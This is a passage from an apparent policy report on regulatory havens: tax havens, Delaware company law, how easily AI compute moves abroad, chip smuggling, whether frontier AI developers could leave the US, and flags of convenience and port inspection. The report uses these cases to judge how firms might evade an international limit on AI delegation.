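The country could therefore close both havens for $4 million with a joint offer that pays out only if both accept, because neither can then hope to be the last one open. Approaching them one at a time would cost $10 million, with $2 million for A and then $8 million for B. If raising a dollar through other taxes costs society $1.50, closing both havens is worth at most $6 million to the country, so the joint offer is worth making and the separate offers are not. Elsayyad and Konrad prove that, in their model, separate offers always cost more than closure is worth.

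Closing only one haven leaves the country worse off than closing neither. The country collects some extra tax, but it has paid for the closure, and its residents now pay monopoly prices to the remaining haven. If the country cannot make a joint offer to both havens, it is cheapest to start with the one with the most loyal customers. Elsayyad and Konrad observed that the wealthy countries of the OECD were mostly signing agreements with smaller havens.

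The model uses payments rather than sanctions for simplicity. It also assumes that no new haven can open, which looks doubtful given how easily states copied the British Virgin Islands. New havens would limit the price that the last remaining haven could demand, but the payments might then never end, and a state might even become a haven in the hope of being paid to stop. An agreement on AI delegation would have the same difficulty if it recruited permissive states one by one, since each new member would make staying out more valuable for the rest.

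### Do havens do any good?

Slemrod and Wilson (2009), in *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens*, argue that closing even some havens would help non-haven countries. In their model, havens sell firms ways to conceal income. The money firms spend on concealment and governments spend trying to stop it is wasted. Raising a tax leads to more concealment, so governments set taxes too low. Closing a few of the larger havens makes everyone better off, including the remaining havens.

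This contradicts Elsayyad and Konrad, who find that closing some havens can be worse than closing none. In both models the remaining havens charge more, but customers respond differently. In Slemrod and Wilson's model, firms buy less concealment when the price rises. In Elsayyad and Konrad's, owners of mobile money keep using the haven until the fee exceeds the tax, so a higher price mostly transfers money from them to the haven. Firms avoiding a limit on AI delegation would probably behave more as Slemrod and Wilson assume. If havens charged more, the lender in the earlier example might still leave to save fifteen salaries, but a much smaller increase would deter a lender that stood to save only two.

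Wilson's 2014 survey also covers economists who think havens can soften tax competition. Niels Johannesen argues that havens with zero tax take business away from countries with moderately low taxes. Those countries then gain little from their low rates and may raise them. James Hines argues that havens let governments keep high taxes on firms that can't easily move, while mobile firms reduce their taxes through a haven and keep investing.

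Wilson is sceptical of using havens to give mobile firms a discount, because both firms and governments waste resources in the process. He cites his model with Steeve Mongrain, in which countries that offer foreign firms a special tax rate collect five-ninths of the revenue they would collect with one rate for everyone. That figure assumes the costs of moving are spread evenly across firms. If many firms can move cheaply, the special rate may raise more revenue than a single rate.

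Laffitte's evidence partly supports both sides. On average, countries near new havens did not lose significant income or total tax revenue, but they taxed capital less and made up the revenue by raising taxes on workers, who couldn't leave.

The argument applies poorly to limits on AI delegation, even if havens do soften tax competition. A government that loses tax from one firm can collect it from another, but if a lender escapes a rule that a person must review its refusals, extra review at a different lender does not help the applicants the first one turned down.

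### Delaware and the market for company law

Some scholars think that competition between legal systems improves the law, regardless of its effect on taxes. The basic idea comes from Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). If people can move freely between towns, they will choose the one whose taxes and services suit them, which gives towns a reason to offer what people want. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is similarly favourable towards small offshore jurisdictions that compete in a "law market" for companies' legal residence. *Tax competition and the race to the bottom*, by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, describes havens in the same market as luring large technology companies with lax financial regulation, weak corporate governance or weak data privacy.

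Most of the evidence comes from Delaware. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between a company's shareholders and its directors, so a company can switch to another state's law by reincorporating there, without moving its staff or factories. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that this had started a race to the bottom. Managers have great influence over where a company incorporates, so a state that wants incorporation fees will write law that favours managers over shareholders. Cary wanted minimum federal standards.

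Roberta Romano's *Law as a Product* (1985) defends Delaware, arguing that if its law let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies and managers would find it harder to raise money. Romano also argues that Delaware's dependence on company fees makes it trustworthy, because it would lose revenue if it let its law deteriorate.

Evidence from share prices gives some support to Romano's view. Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) found that between 1981 and 1996, Delaware companies were worth somewhat more than similar companies elsewhere. But Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found that the advantage was confined to smaller firms and did not last beyond the mid-1990s. Neither result suggests much of a race to the bottom, though share prices wouldn't reflect any harm to people who don't own shares.

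Delaware has faced stronger competition since 2024. That January its Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion, though the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. In June 2024 Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's incorporation to Texas, where it already had its headquarters. SpaceX also moved to Texas, and Dropbox chose Nevada, where shareholders find it harder to hold directors liable. In March 2025 Delaware amended its law to protect more deals involving controlling shareholders from lawsuits and to narrow the records shareholders can demand. It changed its law when rivals threatened its income, as the havens in Laffitte's data did.

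Cary would presumably have seen this as confirmation, since the state weakened shareholders' rights so that the people who control companies wouldn't leave. Tesla's move fits Romano's view better, because the shareholders voted for it. At Dropbox the founder had enough votes to decide alone, so other shareholders who objected could only sell their shares. Few of the state's many companies have left so far, and it is too early to know whether investors will put a lower value on the ones that did.

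Which of them is right about Delaware matters less for AI delegation. Romano's argument depends on shareholders, who can refuse to buy shares in a company incorporated under law that treats them badly. Tiebout's depends on each town's choices not affecting people in other towns. A loan applicant rejected by an AI agent has no shares to sell and did not choose where the lender was incorporated. The lender's investors might even pay more for its shares because it avoids the cost of reviewing applications.

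## How easily can AI computing be moved abroad?

A company that rents its AI can often switch to servers in another country within days, while a company that owns large data centres would need years to replace them abroad. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI will make companies generally more mobile, because AI labour can move between data centres while human workers tend to stay in one place. It predicts that firms will choose locations based on regulation, electricity prices and the availability of inference compute. A government can change its regulations faster than it can add power stations and chips.

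The table gives rough times for moving each part of an automated business, assuming that the firm has the money and nobody objects.

| What the firm moves | Rough time | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Minutes to hours | The model's owner, or a government that controls its export |
| Rented inference | Hours to weeks | The cloud company, the model's developer and their home governments |
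| Chips, into a finished building | Weeks to months | Chip makers and governments that control exports |
| Data centre | One to several years | The host government and local planners |
| Electricity supply | Months to many years | The grid operator and power companies |
| Staff | Months | The staff themselves and immigration officials |
| Payment services | Weeks to months | Banks, card networks and their regulators |

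### Model files and rented inference

A trained model is a file of numbers called parameters, or weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second would transfer it in about 13 minutes. Over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit a second, it would take a little over two hours.

The lender in the earlier example may not have such a file. Some developers, such as DeepSeek in China, publish their models' weights, and anyone can copy them to a server anywhere. Other developers keep the weights secret and sell access, so the lender sends its loan applications to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The lender then has no file to move, but it can often ask the cloud company to process the work in another country. The change may take an afternoon, though a careful lender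 would spend some weeks testing it. The developer or the cloud company could also refuse to serve the lender from the haven, and the lender would then have to change models to move there.

The computing involved is small enough for almost any country to host. Suppose the lender's agents read and write 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) for each of its 1,000 daily applications, and one server handles 5,000 tokens a second. The day's 200 million tokens would take about 11 hours. A single server with eight recent chips has enough memory for the trillion-parameter model and draws around 14 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen American homes.

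### When distance matters

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a 10,000-kilometre route adds at least 50 milliseconds each way, or 100 milliseconds for a request and its response. An agent abroad that sends 50 requests one after another to the lender's systems at home would take five seconds longer, which hardly matters if the application takes several minutes.

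A delay of a tenth of a second matters for some tasks. Trading firms compete over far shorter delays. In a phone conversation, the delay adds to the time the AI system needs to answer, and people notice pauses of a few tenths of a second. It is unsafe to steer a vehicle or stop a factory robot from another continent if the machine needs to react at once. Multiplayer games and fraud checks at a shop's till also leave little time.

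Badly designed software can turn a small delay into a large one. If an agent abroad makes 10,000 successive queries to a database at home, and each takes a tenth of a second, it will wait 1,000 seconds, nearly 17 minutes. The firm could fix this by copying the database abroad, but privacy law might forbid that even where the limit on delegation no longer applies. Most hiring, credit and purchasing decisions can wait a tenth of a second, so distance would not stop firms from moving abroad most of the decisions that a limit on delegation would probably cover.

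### Chips, buildings and electricity

Installing chips is fairly quick once a building is ready. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that it started earning money from hardware about three months after receiving it, and by late 2025 this took only weeks, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI.

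The building and its power supply take much longer. Kazakhstan, for example, expects to wait more than a year for its Nvidia and Firebird site. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists power, cooling, latency (delay) and reliability as limits on moving compute. It notes that a region short of grid capacity or water faces these limits no matter how good its software is.

Many traditional havens don't have enough electricity for the largest AI systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, needed 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 American households. It also found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year since 2019. The Cayman Islands' entire electricity system peaks at less than 200 megawatts. Cayman could register an AI developer or host the lender's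 one server, but it couldn't house a cluster the size of Colossus without building a much larger grid.

A firm that left its chips behind would also struggle to replace them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production was now limiting how much new AI computing could be built, and that chip factories take years to expand.

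But an owner can move most of its computing abroad without shipping any used machines, by installing new chips there. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and the world's total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If a developer triples its compute in a year and puts every new chip abroad, two-thirds of its compute will be abroad at the end of the year, and eight-ninths after a second year like that. A government that wants to keep AI computing at home therefore has to watch where firms build, and guarding existing sites will matter less each year.

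### People and payments

A lender that has automated its decisions needs few staff in the haven, but a frontier developer (one that builds the most capable models) employs hundreds of specialists who are hard to replace. It can offer them money to move but can't make them go, and competitors at home would gladly hire those who stay.

Even the small lender, which can move its servers in an afternoon, may still need the cooperation of institutions in the country it left. It has to pay out loans and collect instalments in its borrowers' currency, so it needs a bank or payment company with access to that country's payment system. A bank may spend weeks or months checking a new foreign company, particularly one whose business is avoiding the country's rules, but it can close the account much faster. Payment companies can also withdraw quickly. Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in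 Russia within days of announcing it in March 2022.

### Where the compute is now

Most AI compute is in the United States. In March 2025, the country had about 75% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' database, and China had about 15%. The American systems had computing performance equal to 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. The database covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers, so the true totals are much higher, but the researchers checked the national shares against other data and think they are roughly right.

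Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference between 75% and 72% doesn't show that the American share is falling.

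AI computing looks more evenly spread when counted by location instead of by chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) surveyed nine large cloud providers with about 70% of the world market and found 132 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, with AI chips. These were spread across 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Nine of the 33 countries had chips suited only to inference, but inference is all the lender needs. Brazil was the only South American country with one of these regions, so a firm attracted to Argentina by President Milei's promises would have had to rent computing in another country or find a smaller provider.

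A firm that only rents inference therefore has dozens of countries to choose from, while a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips has very few. If the United States stayed out of an agreement to limit AI delegation, it would be the obvious haven. Companies from the countries that joined could immediately rent computing there from suppliers they already use, and no small state could offer anything comparable.

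Moving to a server in another country also may not escape American law, because an American company may run the server. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish a data centre's location from its ownership. The Decoder reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%.

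International law allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad, so Washington could order an American cloud company to cut off a customer in Malaysia or Brazil. The reach of this power is uncertain because Richardson and colleagues could not identify any operator for projects that made up 36% of the investment in their data, which end in 2024. They also point out that a legal claim over a data centre does not guarantee control, since the host country may give the company contrary orders. Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

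### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is the best-documented case of computing moving after a ban. Miners earn coins by running specialised machines that guess at a numerical puzzle, and the rate of guessing is called the hashrate. China's government banned mining in June 2021. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows that the worldwide hashrate fell to 57 exahashes (57 billion billion guesses) a second on 27 June. By 21 December it had recovered to 194, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.

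| Country | Share of hashrate, August 2021 | Share of hashrate, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | 0% | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The movement was strikingly fast, but the ban didn't cause all of it. Rauchs (2021) showed in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share was already falling sharply before June. Some of the later recovery came from new machines. The main destination was the United States, not a small haven. The American share had doubled to nearly 22% in the first half of 2021, and it kept growing after the ban. The Cambridge researchers suggest cheap electricity, available hosting space and favourable state laws as possible reasons.

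China's return is harder to interpret. Its reported hashrate was practically zero in July and August, then jumped to 30 exahashes a second in September, more than a fifth of the world total. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which infers miners' locations from their internet addresses, thinks many Chinese miners had never stopped and were using foreign relay services to hide where they were. If so, much of the mining that seemed to have moved abroad had stayed in China. China still had 14% of the world's mining at the end of October 2025, according to figures from the data firm Hashrate Index in South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025).

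A limit on AI delegation could produce the same confusion. A lender might claim that its decisions came from a server in a haven, or that a person at home had approved them. Officials would need more than internet addresses to check either claim. A regulator that counted apparent departures would overestimate how many firms had moved and underestimate how many were breaking the rule at home.

Kazakhstan's experience shows that relocation carries risks for both the host country and the companies that move there. Bitcoin mining in the country peaked in October 2021 at 27 exahashes a second. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend operations, and the government raised taxes and pursued unregistered miners. All this began less than a year after Kazakhstan became a popular destination. A similar change would hurt the owner of an AI data centre much more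 than a miner, because miners can move again but the data centre's owner needs a decade to recover its costs.

Miners are also unusually mobile because they have no customers to serve, send very little data and can operate in crude buildings. AI clusters need better cooling and much faster connections between machines, so moving a large one would probably take more than six months. The lender would need less time because it can leave its old server behind and rent another.

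### Data centres in Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much of the city-state's electricity and land. It ended the pause in January 2022, but in 2023 it awarded only about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four operators. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had around 10 megawatts in 2021. By mid-2024 the research firm DC Byte put it at about 1,600 megawatts, but this included sites under construction or in early planning, so the capacity in operation was much smaller.

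Johor had cheap land and more available power, and it is close enough to Singapore that the distance adds almost no delay. Singapore's existing data centres stayed in place, while developers built new ones across the border. The rapid growth in AI chips makes this pattern predictable, since most of the computing that will exist in a few years has no location yet.

The pause cannot explain all of Johor's growth, because worldwide demand for AI computing rose sharply in the same years. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that have announced or opened cloud regions in Malaysia. It also lists the Malaysian group YTL, which has announced its own data centres and AI chips. Some of this investment would probably have come without the pause. Singapore also restricted only the building of data centres, so a Singaporean firm that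 rented a server in Johor was not evading any rule. A limit on delegation would give firms a different motive for computing abroad, but they could use the same sites.

### Chinese firms in Southeast Asia

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded partly by using chips in other countries. For example, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers, with about 2,300 chips, after it had found a customer for them, the Shanghai company INF Tech. The chips stayed in Jakarta, and INF Tech used them from China.

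A Chinese company that can't import a chip can often still rent it legally through a foreign cloud service. In April 2026 Epoch AI described this as generally permitted under American export controls, subject to restrictions on certain uses and checks against sanctions lists. That could change if the Commerce Department tightens its rules or if a bill like the Remote Access Security Act becomes law. The act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the government control remote use of chips as it controls their export.

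The lender could use the same gap in reverse. A rule about where servers are does not bind a person who uses them from somewhere else, unless it also covers remote users. The gap in the export controls may have been partly intentional, since the United States wanted to sell chips to Southeast Asia. Anyone drafting a limit on delegation would have to decide whether remote use counts.

Other chips went to China illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, although it is indirect evidence. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers using all routes had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Export controls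 evidently made large quantities of chips harder to obtain but didn't stop them from reaching China.

### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a frontier AI company probably couldn't escape American control altogether. The company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, since the US government could seize or switch off whatever it left behind.

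The president could stop most of this without asking Congress. Moving controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the same company owns them at both ends, so the government could refuse permission. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Managers who broke either set of rules could go to prison. The company could hardly leave in secret, because it would have to relocate hundreds of people and, in Redwood's estimate, millions of chips.

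A company could instead abandon its American assets and start again. But it would need new chips, and the United States could threaten to cut manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they supplied it. It would also lose its American investors, and banks that do business in the United States would avoid it. Redwood concludes that such a company would fall behind its competitors unless it started very far ahead. If that is right, governments should largely discount developers' threats to leave, such as OpenAI's earlier warning about regulatory arbitrage.

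Critics doubt that the US government would be so determined to stop AI developers from leaving, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia was preparing in April 2026 to export its H200 chip there after a pause in official sales. Redwood Research replies that chip sales earn money for American companies, while losing a leading developer would benefit almost nobody in the United States. This seems right for an announced departure, which would be a political humiliation. It is less clear that an administration would act against a favoured company that moved slowly and kept many jobs at home.

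The legal argument is weakest for model weights. Redwood writes that moving the intellectual property would be illegal, but the United States has no general export control on weights, since the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have restricted some of them. The president could try to use IEEPA, but the act exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a file of numbers is information. Copying the file abroad may take 13 minutes, so the developer could also do that before any order arrived. Redwood argues that courts would uphold an order blocking a departure, even though they ruled against President Trump's tariffs, because the tariffs were taxes and IEEPA clearly concerns prohibitions.

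However, a stolen or exported file is of limited use to a frontier developer without chips. The chips that many smugglers brought into China over several years, through 2025, are estimated to equal less than 40% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone was using at the end of that year. Redwood may be too dismissive of smuggling in general, but it is probably right that smuggling could not supply a company like OpenAI.

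Gradual departure is harder to rule out. Over two or three years, a developer could open offices abroad, place most of its new chips there and let its American sites become a small part of the business. A Biden administration rule would have made companies keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but it too has been dropped. Redwood expects a political backlash even against a slow move, and thinks the government could still restrict the supply of chips. Both are plausible, but a backlash depends on officials noticing early and agreeing that several ordinary business decisions amount to an exit. The developer would also need a suitable host country, and few have both enough electricity for its data centres and enough independence to resist American pressure. Europe also has much less venture capital than the United States.

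Redwood's argument also covers only companies that move completely out of American reach. It excludes the option, suggested by some critics, of incorporating in Europe while using American data centres, because Washington could still switch off the servers. But if a limit on delegation covered only companies incorporated in participating countries, a company might avoid it just by reincorporating elsewhere, even if it remained thoroughly exposed to American power. Washington would then need both the will and a legal reason to use that power.

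### Owners and renters

The largest AI companies would find it hard to move their computing abroad even if they rent it. Google and Meta own most of the compute they use, and xAI has its own sites, so they would have to move buildings and chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. But OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, more than 100,000 times what the lender's server draws, and no cloud company has that much spare capacity in a haven. Much of Anthropic's compute is on a single Amazon campus in Indiana. Renters of this size can choose among only a few sites. Epoch AI reports that when Anthropic wanted more compute in 2026, it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, both in Memphis, for up to $15 billion a year.

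The American powers that Redwood describes are of little use against the lender. It exports no chips, its departure would attract little notice, and its new server might belong to a company that doesn't know about the agreement. If the cloud company is American, the US government could still order it to refuse such customers, but it would first have to know which of the many small customers were avoiding a human-review rule. The lender could avoid that risk by running a published model on a server from a local provider in the haven. The model might be somewhat less capable and the service less reliable, but the lender may accept that for sorting loan applications if it saves fifteen salaries.

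## How did flags of convenience spread, and what did port inspection change?

A shipowner can change the law that governs a ship by registering it in another country, much as the lender could by reincorporating abroad. A ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, and on the high seas that country is normally the only one that may enforce its law on board. The flag therefore determines which government certifies the lifeboats, which labour law protects the crew and often how much tax the owner pays. An open registry, or flag of convenience, is a national register that accepts ships whose owners have little or no real link to the country.

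### Panama, Liberia and their contractors

American owners began registering ships in Panama in the 1920s, while still owning them and running them on the same routes. In 1922, the owner of two passenger liners, the Reliance and the Resolute, moved them to Panama's registry so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Owners of cargo ships had a more lasting incentive, because US-registered ships carried largely American crews at American wages, while Panama let owners hire anyone and barely taxed them.

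By the late 1940s Panama had raised its fees, and some shipowners worried about its politics. Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, saw a business opportunity and helped Liberia set up a rival register in 1948. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) describes how Panama, Liberia and Honduras then grew popular with owners for their low taxes and light regulation. Trade unions objected that these states could not properly control safety and working conditions on the ships.

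The largest registers still have little to do with where owners live. The table uses figures for the start of 2026 from *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a data page by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Capacity is in millions of deadweight tons, which measure how much weight a ship can carry.

| Largest registers | Capacity | Largest owners | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | Greece | 397 |
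| Panama | 350 | China | 377 |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | Japan | 243 |

The three registers hold about 45% of the world's 2.5 billion tons of shipping. Liberia's register has grown especially fast since 2018, while Panama's has hardly changed in a decade.

Owners gain most from this arrangement, through cheaper crews and lower taxes. The flag state collects registration fees and an annual charge on each ship, but may have to share them with a contractor. Under Liberia's original deal, the government received a quarter of the revenue, a tenth paid for social programmes and Stettinius's company kept the rest. Private companies in Virginia now run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registers. They don't have to publish their accounts, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each side earns.

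Contractors also make it easier for a badly governed state to become a haven. Liberia's register stayed open through the country's civil wars because its staff and records were in the United States. Dharmapala and Hines found that tax havens tend to be well governed, but a ship register apparently needs only a competent manager, who can be in another country. A company register for AI businesses might work the same way, though a data centre could not.

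### The genuine link that nobody defined

Governments first tried to restrict who could use a flag. In 1956 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed requiring a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. One common suggestion was that residents of the flag state should own most of the ship, but national practice varied so much that the Commission left the term undefined. Under its draft, other states had to recognise a ship's nationality only if the link existed. A conference in 1958 removed that condition. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea still requires a genuine link but doesn't define it or set any consequence for lacking one.

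After Guinea seized the Saiga, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, in 1997, it invoked the requirement of a genuine link between a ship and its flag state. It argued that it need not recognise the ship's nationality because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator and so could not control the ship. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999. As Cavalcanti de Mello Filho explains, the Tribunal held that the requirement was meant to help flag states carry out their duties and gave other states no grounds to challenge a registration. A state that suspects a flag state of poor control can report the matter to that flag state.

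This leaves a weak remedy against a flag state that doesn't care. But the proposed definition was also poor, since an owner's nationality is little guide to whether anyone inspects the ship. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out that a small state can control a foreign-owned fleet with a few offices in major ports, reputable surveyors and a willingness to remove bad ships from its register.

Governments tried again with a 1986 UN convention on ship registration. It would have required a satisfactory share of the crew to be nationals or residents of the flag state, according to *Registration of Ships*, a summary by the international ports association IAPH. The company that owned the ship would have had to be established in the flag state, have its main place of business there, or have a local representative.

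The convention needs 40 states with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect. The treaty's official record, the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies sur les conditions d'immatriculation des navires* (1986), lists only 15. Panama, the Marshall Islands, Greece, China and Japan have stayed out. Liberia joined in 2005, but this placed no obligations on it while the convention was not in force. Even if the convention had taken effect, it might have changed little, because an owner could have met its requirements by hiring a representative in Monrovia. Companies would be tempted to do the same under an agreement on AI delegation that required them to have a "genuine" presence in their home country.

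### Inspection in port

A country can inspect a foreign ship in port, even if it can't control the ship on the high seas, because the port is in its territory. European governments had strong reason to do so after 1978, when the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 fourteen maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, which coordinates port state control, the system under which countries inspect foreign ships that enter their ports and can detain them. The Paris MoU now has 28 members, including Canada, though Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022.

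Inspectors under the Paris memorandum enforce international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions, not the memorandum's own rules. They give no easier treatment to ships whose flag states have not ratified these conventions, so an owner can't avoid the standards in the memorandum's ports by registering in such a state. Owners can still get low taxes and cheap labour, so port inspection removes only some of the advantages of a flag of convenience.

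Each member of the Paris MoU originally aimed to inspect a quarter of the ships that called at its own ports. Since 2011 the members have tried to inspect every ship that visits the region, according to the ship insurer UK P&I Club's circular *New Inspection Regime* (2010). The Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* lists inspection intervals of 5 to 6 months for high-risk ships, 10 to 12 for standard-risk ships and 24 to 36 for low-risk ships, and certain events can trigger an extra inspection at any time.

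A points system identifies high-risk ships. A bulk carrier gets two points for its type and one more if it is over 12 years old. A flag with a very bad record adds two. A ship also gets points for earlier detentions or for a company with a poor record, and five points make it high-risk. An old bulk carrier with no other problems therefore has five points under the flag of Comoros but only three under that of the Marshall Islands. The owner halves the number of routine inspections by choosing the better flag. A low-risk ship must meet every condition on a separate list, including a flag with a good record and proof that the flag state has undergone an international audit.

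An inspector starts with the certificates and the general condition of the ship, and looks more closely if something seems wrong. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections that year, and inspectors found at least one deficiency in 9,879 of them. Fire safety accounted for 17% of all deficiencies, structure and electrical equipment for 12%, and crew health, medical care and welfare for 10%. Fire doors and seafarers' employment agreements were common problems.

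Most deficiencies lead only to an order to fix them. If a ship is clearly dangerous to its crew, other people or the environment, the inspector detains it until the owner makes the essential repairs. Inspectors did this 688 times in 2025. A ship that earns $15,000 a day loses $75,000 during a five-day detention, plus the cost of repairs. Owners probably respond more to that loss than to a letter sent to their flag state.

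The members can also ban a ship from all their ports. They issued 45 bans between 2023 and 2025, 33 of them for repeated detentions. Another 11 were for not going to the repair yard that the inspectors had agreed to, and one was for leaving port despite being detained. A first ban lasts at least three months, and later ones last longer.

### White, grey and black flags

The Paris MoU also ranks flag states, using three years of inspections and treating a 7% detention rate as the dividing line. If N is the number of inspections, the formulas are:

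Black limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

White limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the Black list, one with fewer than the white limit goes on the White list, and any flag in between goes on the Grey list. The square root in the limits allows for chance, so one unlucky month does not put a flag with few inspections on the Black list.

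Panama-flagged ships had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025. A 7% detention rate would mean 401 detentions, and the white and black limits are 369 and 433. Panama had 338, so it is White. Comoros-flagged ships had 254 inspections and 59 detentions, far above their black limit of 25.

The ranking gives a flag state a commercial reason to be careful about which ships it registers. Owners of good ships prefer a flag on the White list because it brings fewer inspections, and a register that accepts too many bad ships may lose the good ones. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) reports that growth in the register business is concentrating in the most trusted flags and describes White list status as part of what they sell. Romano made roughly the same argument about Delaware, but investors valued Delaware's law voluntarily, while in shipping inspectors had to create the penalty for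 choosing a bad flag.

### Do the inspections work?

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, provides some evidence from 4,080 Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, the number of deficiencies was 63% lower than at the previous inspection.

Inspection probably caused some, but perhaps not all, of this improvement. A ship that happens to be in unusually poor condition at one inspection will tend to do better at the next, even if its owner does nothing special. The worst ships may also have stopped calling at Swedish ports, which would leave them out of the repeat inspections. A more convincing test would compare inspected ships with similar uninspected ones.

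Ships that are safer in port should also have fewer accidents at sea, but this is harder to establish. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) credits port inspection with a major role in the fall in accidents during the previous decade. Navigation equipment and ship design also improved over that period, so the size of inspection's role is uncertain.

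Flags also explain less about a ship's condition than their reputations suggest. *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) covers 26,515 inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2006. The ship's age accounted for 40% of what determined detention, the organisation that had certified the ship for 31%, and the place of inspection for 17%. Everything else, including the flag, accounted for the remaining 12%. Many flag states delegate their surveys to private classification societies, which the owner chooses and pays, so a ship's condition can depend more on the society's care than on the government's.

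### Changing flag to avoid inspectors

Because ships under a bad flag are inspected more, an owner may change flags without improving the ship. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, followed 7,500 ships over six years. They used a bivariate probit, which models two yes-or-no outcomes together, here whether a ship changed flag and whether it changed classification society. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to do both, and so were ships that had done so before.

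This is consistent with evasion, but owners also have innocent reasons to change flags. Old ships in poor condition are often sold, and the buyer may use a different flag. The result is still a warning for anyone who plans to rank AI havens by their record, because the worst companies would be the first to leave a jurisdiction that got a bad ranking.

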